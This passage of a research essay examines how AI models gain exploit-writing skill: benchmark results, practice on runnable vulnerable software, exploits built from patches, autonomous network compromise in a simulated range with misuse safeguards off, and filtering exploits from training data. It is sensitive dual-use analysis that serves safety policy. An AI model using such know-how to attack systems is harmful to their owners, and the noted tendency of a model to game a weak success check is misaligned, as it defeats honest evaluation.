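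He and colleagues warn that puzzle scores tend to exaggerate how well a model would do against real systems. A model may also remember a published solution. According to their survey, the developers of the CTFusion benchmark detected 71 cases of memorisation, and success fell by 29% when those cases were removed. The Amazon researchers kept the test puzzles out of their training data, but the original Qwen3 could still have seen solutions during pretraining. That would raise its scores both before and after the researchers' training, so it casts less doubt on the improvement than on the scores themselves.

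### Practice on real software

Practice on real software needs a different kind of check, since ordinary programs do not contain flags. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, builds one from public records. Its tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs and recording which inputs make them fail. A related project, ARVO, collects such flaws in a form others can reproduce.

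In each CyberGym task, the model must write an input that triggers a known flaw. Chen and colleagues explain that the input succeeds if it crashes the unpatched version of the program but not the patched one. Comparing the two versions rules out crashes unrelated to the flaw. CyberGym therefore measures whether a model can produce a proof of concept (PoC), not a working exploit, and it covers mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs.

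This check requires only the old version, the fixed version and a tool that detects memory errors, not a published exploit. CyberGym was designed for testing, but a developer could use the same kind of public records to create training tasks.

Scores on CyberGym have risen quickly. The best early result was 17.9%, according to He and colleagues. In 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3, a model it planned to release with open weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

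GLM-5.3 is especially informative because it has the same pretrained base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai states in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "every gain comes from post-training". The company also reports that hacking ability grew faster than it had expected, and that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploitation.

The improvement was partly deliberate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, describes the method as a scaled-up version of the one used for GLM-5.2, with more, and more varied, environments. Because attempts at difficult tasks can take a long time, Z.ai had already built a system that runs them separately from training. *GLM-5* (2026), the paper on an earlier model in the series,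 reports that this made post-training much more efficient.

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so extra security text in pretraining cannot explain the difference between them. Security text in the shared pretraining data could still be part of the reason practice worked so well. GLM-5.2 was presumably trained on a great deal of public security material, and a model that had never seen any might improve more slowly or get stuck at the start. Comparing the two versions cannot show whether it would.

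Z.ai has also not disclosed its training data, so outsiders do not know where the practice tasks came from. If many of them resembled CyberGym's, the 84.5% would partly reflect familiarity with that kind of task. He et al. similarly argue that pass-or-fail benchmarks in general cannot distinguish broad ability from a close fit to the test. The large gains on exploitation make it less likely that familiarity with CyberGym is the whole explanation.

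A small group can also build practice tasks in large numbers. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that its seven-person team made 69,854 environments from public vulnerability records.

### Runnable software and a way to check success

A model that learns from practice writes its own exploits, but the developer has to supply vulnerable software that runs and a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Both are scarcer than exploit text, though how scarce depends heavily on the software.

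Open-source programs are the easiest to turn into training tasks because old versions usually remain available and AI can now do much of the tedious work of getting them to run. For example, React2Shell would make a simple practice task because anyone can install React 19.0 and compare it with the fixed release. Keeping Davidson's code private for longer would not have stopped anyone from doing this once the fix was out. Artificial flaws like those in *CyberForge* remove the need for real vulnerabilities.

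Commercial products are harder to obtain and run. A company may sell its software only to businesses, forbid customers to test it, or tie it to expensive equipment, such as a hospital scanner or a power station's control system, that a developer cannot download from Exploit-DB. A realistic company network is also hard to reproduce because it has many machines, with users, passwords and years of odd configuration choices.

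A check that an exploit worked can be just as hard to supply. A crash is easy to detect, which helps explain why CyberGym concentrates on memory errors. For a flaw that lets one customer read another's invoices, someone has to define what the attacker should not be able to see and then write a test for it. Chen and colleagues note that BountyBench, a benchmark covering nine kinds of risk, relies on manually written checks for its 40 vulnerabilities. The check also has to be hard to fool, because a model that can pass without breaking the software's security will learn to do that in training.

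Published text still has supporting roles. CVE records help a developer find flaws worth rebuilding, and fixes make before-and-after tests possible. Write-ups are most useful when a model cannot solve a task, because without help it has no successes to learn from. CTF-Dojo's hints provided that help. A stronger model needs hints less often, and its successful attempts can then replace write-ups as training material for weaker models.

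Practice also requires a lot of computing. According to Chen and colleagues, evaluating models on CyberGym took more than $40,000 in fees and over 1,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and training requires many more attempts than testing. Most hobbyists therefore can't afford large-scale practice, but a well-funded company can. Such a company could already create tasks from thousands of old flaws in open-source software. Owners of closed systems could withhold more from it than exploit writers could.

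## What models can do when no exploit has been published

Withholding exploit code matters only if models need it to write exploits. A model that produces a working exploit may have derived it from the flawed program or reproduced something published, and the code can look the same either way. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by controlling what information a model gets, disguising familiar exercises, and testing models on unpublished flaws.

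### Why a fix gives the flaw away

Suppose a program accepts a number without checking its size, and a very large one corrupts the program's memory. The fix will probably add a check. Anyone who compares the two versions can see where the check is and which numbers it rejects, and those numbers corrupt memory in the old version. They would still have to find out how an outsider could get such a number to that part of the program, and what the outsider would gain by it.

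Researchers automated some of this work long before large language models existed. *Good News for Script Kiddies?* (Jin, Fu and Li, 2025) recounts that David Brumley and colleagues showed in 2008 that hints from patches could help generate exploits. In 2009 another team published a technique for generating exploits that take control of a running program, and an end-to-end system followed in 2011. These tools handled only particular programs or kinds of flaw and took a lot of expertise to use. Carlini and colleagues now call a patch "a roadmap to the bug", and Project Zero no longer counts on any delay between a patch and an exploit.

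Developers of open-source software often commit a fix, which can show an attacker where the flaw is, before anyone announces the flaw. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) compared the dates of GitHub fixes for 26,803 CVEs with the dates of the CVE records. In 97.1% of cases the developers had committed the fix first, by a median of 18 days and an average of 147. Some of these fixes were public for less time than the gap suggests, because a project can prepare a fix in private and publish it later with its original date. The sample also covers only CVEs that link to a fix on GitHub, and fewer than a tenth of all CVEs do.

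### What a model can do with a description

Fang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 known flaws that they could reproduce, which ruled out closed-source products. Given the CVE description, OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%), while GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and the open-source vulnerability scanners in the test exploited none. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one (7%).

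GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws when given the CVE descriptions and 1 without them. The descriptions contain no exploits, so the drop mostly shows that GPT-4 was much worse at finding a flaw than at exploiting one. It does not show that GPT-4 worked out the exploits itself, because all 15 flaws were public and the agent might have remembered an exploit or looked one up.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the information more finely in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*. They chose 100 flaws published between 2017 and 2024 in open-source web applications, and spent more than 600 hours getting the vulnerable versions to run. They then asked GPT-4o and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 for a proof of concept, adding information in stages.

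| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| The above, and the full source of the changed files | 21% | 34% |
| Relevant functions from elsewhere in the program | 38% | 54% |
| Step-by-step prompts, worked examples and feedback on failures | 68% | 72% |

The models succeeded more often when they were given more of the program. This suggests that they were working from the code, because the description should have been enough to identify the right PoC if they had mainly been reproducing published ones. The code may also have helped them recall published PoCs. By far the most common reason for failure was that the model lacked information about how the application's files and pages fitted together. Anyone can get that information by downloading the application, even if no exploit has been published.

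The last row is weaker evidence that models can manage without published exploits, because a worked example teaches them a little about writing exploits. GPT-4o's largest gain, 30 points, is also in that row.

Zhao and colleagues submitted some of the PoCs to public databases, and the NVD accepted 14 and Exploit-DB accepted 9. A developer who collects Exploit-DB today therefore gets some exploits that a model wrote from public information, which shows that models can help fill gaps in the archive.

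### What a model can do with only the fix

Tran and colleagues removed the description too. Their test covers 190 flaws in JavaScript packages. For each flaw, the model gets the package, the code change that fixed it, and the developer's commit message. It must identify the kind of flaw, write its own report about it, and then write a proof-of-concept exploit, which the researchers run to see whether it works.

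They compared simply asking the model to do this with using PoCGen, a specialised tool that combines a model with automatic program analysis. They then added their own system, PoCEvolve, to each method. PoCEvolve keeps the failed attempts, has a model judge which parts of the instructions were at fault, and rewrites the instructions for the next try.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
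| Asking the model directly | 19.5% | 77.9% |
| Asking directly, with PoCEvolve | 28.4% | 85.3% |
| PoCGen | 48.4% | 64.2% |
| PoCGen, with PoCEvolve | 58.4% | 79.5% |

PoCEvolve helps in every case, but the choice of model matters much more. Switching from the old, small GPT-4o-mini to Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus quadrupled the success rate of a plain request. PoCGen more than doubled the older model's score but lowered the newer one's, which suggests that much of the expertise researchers had built into the tool hindered the newer model. The most expensive configuration cost about 25 cents per flaw.

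One of the researchers' examples is a package for reading badly formatted data. Its developer had labelled the change "(probably) fixed REDOS issues", which names the type of flaw. A REDOS flaw lets an attacker tie up a program with input that takes extremely long to process. Each of PoCGen's failed attempts met some of the conditions for an exploit but lost others while correcting a mistake. PoCEvolve's successful version met them all at once. It needed only the package, the fix and the record of its own failures.

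These figures come from flaws that were already public, and some were years old, so Qwen3.7-Plus's training data may have included descriptions of them. The test covers five kinds of flaw common in JavaScript, most of which are easier to trigger than memory errors in a browser or an operating system. A PoC for one of these flaws would also need more work to become a reliable attack.

### Ten minutes after a public fix

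Anil Madhavapeddy maintains cohttp, a component that handles web traffic for programs written in OCaml. In August 2026 he received a private report, through the trading firm Jane Street, of a path traversal flaw that Claude Fable had found. Madhavapeddy (2026) describes what happened next in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*.

Before studying the problem closely, he pointed an agent running the model DeepSeek V4 Pro at the code with only a general idea of what kind of mistake to look for. It found several related flaws and, in under a minute, built an exploit that worked on a server on his own machine. He then quietly proposed the fix in cohttp's public repository so that other developers could check it. About ten minutes later, his website's logs showed requests that matched the flaw.

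Madhavapeddy concludes that automated systems are watching public repositories for security fixes. That is plausible, but the timing of requests to one server is weak evidence for it. Attackers constantly scan the internet for path traversal flaws, and a log does not record why somebody sent a request. His own experiment is more convincing because he knows the agent had the code and a hint, but no patch or published exploit.

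He also cites marimo, a Python programming tool, which attackers tried to exploit nine hours after a flaw in it was announced, when no PoC was public. Broader statistics are harder to interpret. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, gives an average time from disclosure to exploitation of 2.3 years in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. Averages for very recent flaws leave out exploits that have yet to appear, which may account for part of this fall. The figures also combine attackers who wrote their own exploit with those who copied one.

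How much a hint helps depends on the flaw. The security company Semgrep gave five models, three of them leading commercial ones, the files containing two flaws that Mythos Preview had found (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). None found either flaw without what Semgrep calls extremely revealing hints. Path traversal is a familiar kind of mistake, so a rumour narrows the search a great deal, but the Mythos flaws were subtler. Semgrep sells tools for finding flaws, so it has some interest in showing that a model alone is not enough, but the result fits the gap that Fang and colleagues found two years earlier between finding a flaw and using it.

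### Disguised exercises and private flaws

To test for memorisation, Jin and colleagues took five programs from SEED Labs, a public set of security exercises for students, and removed the guiding comments. They then made a second copy of each program in which every variable and function had a meaningless name, such as a number. The flaw and the solution stayed the same. A second model criticised each attempt and prompted for a better one, for up to 15 rounds.

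No model solved any of the disguised programs, though some may have solved two of the originals. Dolphin-Mistral, a small model without the usual restrictions, showed the clearest sign of memorization. It made the fewest mistakes on the originals but far more once the names had changed. Jin and colleagues suspect that it had trained on the SEED material. Another explanation they offer is that names help a model understand what code does, as they help people.

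One exercise involves an attack that depends on lucky timing and so needs many tries, but in 60% of attempts at the exercise, the models did not repeat the attack. Jin and colleagues think the models had learned what such an attack looks like without learning why it works, though they call this speculation.

This result can't be assumed to hold for current models. The strongest model tested was GPT-4o, which usually made only one or two errors, and the others were small. Reasoning models came out during the research, too late to be included. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports later tests by the security company Forescout. A year before the 2026 tests, 93% of models had failed at developing exploits, while in 2026 half produced working exploits on their own.

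Noah Lebovic's benchmark uses flaws that his team found and never published, so a model cannot have memorized the answers. One of these flaws let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. The benchmark has ten scenarios, and a model gets full marks only if it finds and exploits the flaw without help. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, reports that the Chinese model GLM 5.1 did better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but worse than the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A small Qwen model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios. The previous generation of small Qwen models could not complete the evaluation.

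A large model from that previous generation, Qwen 3.5, scored well on public benchmarks and badly on this one. Familiarity with the public tests is a natural explanation, and a good reason to trust results on the private flaws more. But outsiders cannot check those flaws, and there are only ten scenarios. The flaws may also be of ordinary kinds, in which case a model trained on many published accounts of account takeovers would have an advantage, even if nobody had written about that particular bank.

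ExploitBench, which Brumley built with Seunghyun Lee, offers another check because it uses flaws with known dates. It contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and gives the model a vulnerable version and the patch. Cheng and colleagues reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 for 21 of the flaws. A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% for that model. The same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an Italian commentary on the release.

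Memory could explain some of that difference, since many of the original flaws had been public for years and people had written exploits for them. But OpenAI used the rebuilt version because the first had become too easy to tell strong models apart, and the newer flaws may also be harder, for instance because V8's defences have improved. The 39.0% result is more useful than the difference because the newer flaws were probably too recent to be in the training data, and the model still made considerable progress on them with a patch to start from.

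Published exploits for a V8 flaw from 2023 worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost always. Lee had privately discussed the same approach with someone who had written one of the earlier exploits, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. He knew of no public information about the technique. Copying cannot explain an exploit that differs from every public one, though the model may still have built it from documented parts.

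Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 attacks that postdate the training data of every model in the test. The attacks targeted smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital money without a bank. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next best model. In ExploitGym, a separate test on 898 flaws, models received a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it. Mythos Preview broke into 226 of the targets, but it broke into 69 of those only through a flaw other than the one described.

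### Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days for the same reason that Lebovic uses private flaws. They point out that when a model is tested on known flaws, it is hard to tell a new ability from a remembered solution.

The researchers give the model very little help. They place it in an isolated copy of a computer that has the program and its source code but no internet connection, and essentially just ask it to find a vulnerability. They run many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file, and another copy then checks whether each reported flaw is real and important. Some Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked for exploits in the evening and had a complete one by the next morning, so the skill evidently did not come from them.

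Within several hours, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers, and wrote an exploit for it. The flaw let anyone on the internet take complete control of a machine running a particular file-sharing service. Another company had shown that the earlier Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

Exploit development improved abruptly between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests on a set of Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* looked at about fifteen security benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

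Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans did not produce a working exploit for any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine. The researchers gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked promising and exploited more than half of those. The researchers acknowledge that it could conceivably have known about these flaws already, but they doubt that this explains the results, since its exploits for new flaws were just as sophisticated.

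Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill to general progress rather than explicit training. This rules out deliberate training in exploitation, like the practice Z.ai gave GLM-5.3, but it doesn't establish how much the model learned from exploits in its pretraining data.

The flaw in FreeBSD was new, but the exploit's main technique is a standard one that security researchers have taught and written about for years. Carlini and colleagues describe the exploit as relatively straightforward. The model had to adapt the technique rather than invent one, and part of that work was splitting the attack into several parts because the whole would not fit.

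### The December 2026 test on a hardened network

Attacking a whole network involves more than exploiting one program, and public material about a target helps less when its designers have not deliberately included a way in. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, worked with the security firm SpecterOps to build a simulated company network of this kind, called Zero Energy. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and its network has separate sections for office work, administration and research.

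AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its last. No model had completed an older AISI network, which was small and weakly defended, until April, when Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

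The models' objective was to obtain the credentials of the research section's chief administrator, and they received no advice on how to do it. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes how they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier networks. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

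AISI attached a long list of conditions:

- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One of Windows' protections for stored credentials was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
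- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment, unlike most companies' networks.

Some of these conditions made the task easier. The router mistake is the most problematic because it removed a stage that the designers had intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and failed every time, so the conditions do not explain the difference between the models. Real networks might also be easier in some respects, since old equipment and careless users often give an attacker a way in.

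*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, sounds more cautious. Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two results are compatible if "hardened" means something stricter in Irregular's tests. In a separate test of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Nobody was watching Zero Energy, so a weakness in avoiding detection would have hindered the models little.

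The models also had access to published exploits during the test. They started from a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers that OffSec maintains and that normally comes with Metasploit and a copy of Exploit-DB. No archive contained a route through this particular network, so the models had to do their own research to find one. How much they relied on existing tools, or had learned from decades of public writing about attacks on Windows networks, is a separate question.

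### Matched models, with and without exploits

A model that succeeds on an unpublished flaw did not copy an exploit for that flaw. It may still have learned the skill from exploits for other flaws, because the developers of these models presumably trained all of them on large amounts of public security text.

Answering this would take a different kind of experiment, in which researchers train matched models from scratch. They would train one on ordinary text and code, and a second on the same data with the security material replaced by an equal amount of other technical writing, so that both use the same amount of data and compute. The replacement need not be large, since the filter behind *RedSage* selected only 0.6% of the tokens in a large web crawl. The data for a third model could keep the textbooks, advisories and CVE descriptions and leave out only the exploits and write-ups. Comparing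 this model with the other two would separate the effect of exploit code from that of general security knowledge.

The researchers would then give all three models the same post-training and test them on the same flaws, all published after the training data was collected. As in the study by Zhao and colleagues, they could supply the description, the patch and the code in stages. They would have to disconnect the models from the internet so that the second model could not look up what it had not been trained on.

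The most informative next step would be for the researchers to let all the models practise on the same runnable software and record how many attempts each needed to reach a given level. If the model trained without exploits did as well from the start, the archives would have contributed little, and it would be hard to argue for guarding similar private material. If it started behind and caught up, a rival denied exploits could make up for them with some extra computing and time. Only a lasting gap would mean that models learn something from exploit text that they can't learn from practice, and unpublished exploits would then be worth protecting even though so many are already public.

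Model size is the main practical obstacle. Small models are cheap to train, but they may fail at every exploit whatever they were trained on, as all but one of the models tested by Fang and colleagues did. A graded test such as ExploitBench would help, because it scores 16 separate abilities and can show a difference between two models that both fall short of a full exploit. Even then, a small model might depend on examples that a larger one could do without by reasoning from the program's code. Only a few companies could afford to repeat the comparison at the size of GPT-6 Astra or Mythos Preview.

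The researchers would also have to decide which training data counts as teaching exploitation. Ordinary code repositories contain many fixes for memory errors and missing checks, often with no mention of security. Leaving these in the second model's training data would still teach it what thousands of repaired mistakes looked like, but removing them might make it a worse programmer. It would then be hard to tell whether a poor score came from weaker programming or from the missing exploits.

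## Filtering published exploits out of training sets

An AI developer could leave published exploits out of its next pretraining run without waiting for a comparison of matched models. Researchers have filtered text on biology, medicine and weapons out of training data, which reduced their models' knowledge of those subjects with little downside. Nobody appears to have published the same test for hacking, and ordinary programming data teaches much of the same skill.

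### Finding the material

The simplest filter is a list of websites to exclude. A crawler can easily skip Exploit-DB, the Metasploit repository and the old mailing list archives, but it will still collect copies of their exploits elsewhere. GitHub hosts forks of Exploit-DB alongside the ordinary code that a coding model needs, and people quote exploits in blog posts, forum answers and lecture notes.

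Matching key terms catches copies of a published exploit wherever they appear. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents that could help someone make a weapon, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. More than nine in ten documents passed this check, which was only a text search. Words such as "injection", "overflow" and "exploit" would cause problems in a similar list for hacking because they have harmless meanings in medicine, web design and business.

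A classifier, a small model that scores each document, can take context into account. O'Brien and colleagues used one to recheck some of the flagged documents, and it needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the main model. Suryanto and colleagues used a smaller version of the same classifier to collect security text for *RedSage*, and a developer could use theirs to filter out that text instead.

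Classifiers that filter training data are hard to test properly. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model given written instructions was the most accurate. But when the team added it as a second check on a smaller classifier, the model they trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that its AI-written test documents were too unlike real web pages. A classifier that recognises tidy, AI-written exploits might likewise miss the messy ones on GitHub.

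Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter single tokens instead of whole documents. In one version, called loss masking, the model still reads the unwanted tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. Token filtering helps with documents that are mostly harmless. In the tests of exploits built from patches, one JavaScript package had a change labelled "(probably) fixed REDOS issues". A document filter would have to keep or discard the whole file, while a token filter could hide the label and keep the code. However, the code would still show the mistake and its repair.

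React2Shell has the same problem on a larger scale. Any of these filters could remove its CVE record and Davidson's exploit. But a coding model has to be able to write React code, so its developer would probably keep both the vulnerable and fixed releases in the training set.

### Deciding what counts as exploit knowledge

The obvious things to remove are CVE records and the exploits themselves. A stricter filter would also remove:

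- explanations of the common types of flaw
- techniques for turning a flaw into control of a machine
- descriptions of the defences that make those techniques harder
- manuals for security tools, such as Metasploit and fuzzers
- detailed accounts of real break-ins
- the source code of heavily attacked components, such as the part of Linux that handles network traffic.

The main objection to filtering is that a model that knows nothing about security will write insecure code. People will put that code online without having an expert check it, and attackers will take over their servers. The model might warn them, but someone in a hurry may ignore it.

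This objection is strong against the strictest filter but weaker against a narrower one. A programmer needs to know that unchecked input is dangerous and how to check it. Few programmers need to know how attackers defeat memory protections, because compilers and operating systems apply those protections automatically. Programmers also don't need the details of last year's flaws in unrelated products. An AI developer could therefore keep lessons on secure programming and remove exploits, attack techniques and records of particular flaws.

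Even the narrower filter would remove some useful text. A programmer choosing a component can check CVE records for unsafe versions, and careful programmers run fuzzers on their own code. *RedSage* also suggests that much of the text that helps a model with security is ordinary technical material, since the hand-picked text behind its gains was mostly command-line manuals that any system administrator might use.

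It is unclear how much of this filtering developers already do. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but none explained precisely what it had removed or how well the filter worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to later work.

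### Results from biology, weapons and medicine

O'Brien and colleagues ran the best-known test. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. Their strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They then asked the models biology questions that might be relevant to weapons, excluding those a model could answer by guesswork. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

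O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Their attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and someone who can run it that long can probably run it longer.

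Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. It cut the model's score on multiple-choice weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model got no worse at code, but weapons text has little to do with programming, so a filter for exploits might harm coding ability more. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

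Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best token filter made the largest model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold cut in compute. The token filter slightly hurt performance on biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep. Token filtering had a greater effect on larger models, although even the largest was tiny by current standards.

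How long the effect of filtering lasts depends on how researchers measure it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered medical text out of the training data for a model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. When they added regular training steps that made the model worse at medical text, it needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many.

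The 100,000 tokens are a tiny fraction of the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The most likely reason for the difference is that a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas answering a hard question about a virus takes particular facts. Missing facts may not fully explain the models' resistance. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the arrangement of a model's internal numbers also affects how fast it relearns. Rearranging them can slow relearning without removing any data or changing the model's answers.

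Two related methods keep the unwanted text but try to confine what the model learns from it to parts that the developer can remove afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that this works better than filtering when some documents are mislabelled, because unlabelled biology text still mostly changed the removable part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gets several versions of a model from one training run, each with abilities close to those of a model trained on filtered data. Filtering needs a separate pretraining run for each version. A developer using the modular method could keep the security part for vetted defenders and remove it for everyone else.

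### The closest tests on hacking

Some researchers have tried to remove hacking knowledge after training. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal signals while it runs. The method lowered a small model's score on a multiple-choice cybersecurity test from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, and barely affected its general knowledge. The test did not require the model to carry out an attack.

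Anthropic has come closer to a real test by leaving hacking practice out of training. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. The table compares both models with Mythos 5, using results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
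| Complete V8 exploits on ExploitBench | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Open-source targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Multi-stage attacks completed (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 produced six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, though Anthropic had trained neither model on cyber tasks. Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. AISI still found Opus 5 and Mythos 5 about equally capable on its simulated networks, and Opus 5 completed one company network in 8 of 10 attempts.

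The gap in exploitation might mean that leaving out practice limits exploitation skill in particular. But Mythos 5 may just be the stronger model, and Anthropic attributed the earlier Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general progress too. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 was also far ahead of Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. These comparisons don't measure the effect of filtering text. Opus 5's training data included public web pages up to May 2026, and Anthropic does not list security material among what it removed.

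Anthropic had tried a more direct approach with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. During training, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity capabilities, according to a company statement quoted by ITPro. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who analyses new models, says in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model was more capable overall than Opus 4.6 but about equally good at cybersecurity. The effort may have kept cybersecurity skill at Opus 4.6's level while the model's other abilities improved.

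### Why hacking may be harder to filter than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but works poorly on tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without special knowledge. Exploit archives contain some of this precise knowledge. The details of one flaw in one product appear in few places, so a filter could probably remove most of them.

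General skill at exploitation is different, because much of it is also programming skill. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, predict what the program will do with strange input, work out why it crashed and try again. It does much the same when it fixes an ordinary bug. No company that sells a coding assistant will filter debugging out of its training data. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests how much general ability can contribute to a model's skill at exploitation.

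A filter is therefore likely to work best on the details of particular flaws, which are also the easiest for a model to look up. O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of such lookups by giving their models a passage that contained the answer to each question. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. In hacking, that passage could be a CVE record, an Exploit-DB entry or the patch itself, and capable models often need only the patch.

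Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, stopped the models from using these passages, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. The safeguard would also hinder security work, because a model that cannot process text about a vulnerability cannot help anyone repair it.

Retraining a filtered model would probably be cheaper in hacking too. O'Brien and colleagues hope that attackers will struggle to get good enough data, and note that the collection of dangerous-knowledge questions and documents they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make, but Exploit-DB is free. The finished answers in the Cisco team's cleaned version come to roughly 6 million tokens, three times what Glarou and Jaggi needed to undo their strongest defence. Results from medicine are a poor guide to hacking, and Cisco's training produced only modest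 gains, but an attacker would have enough text.

### Other developers may not filter

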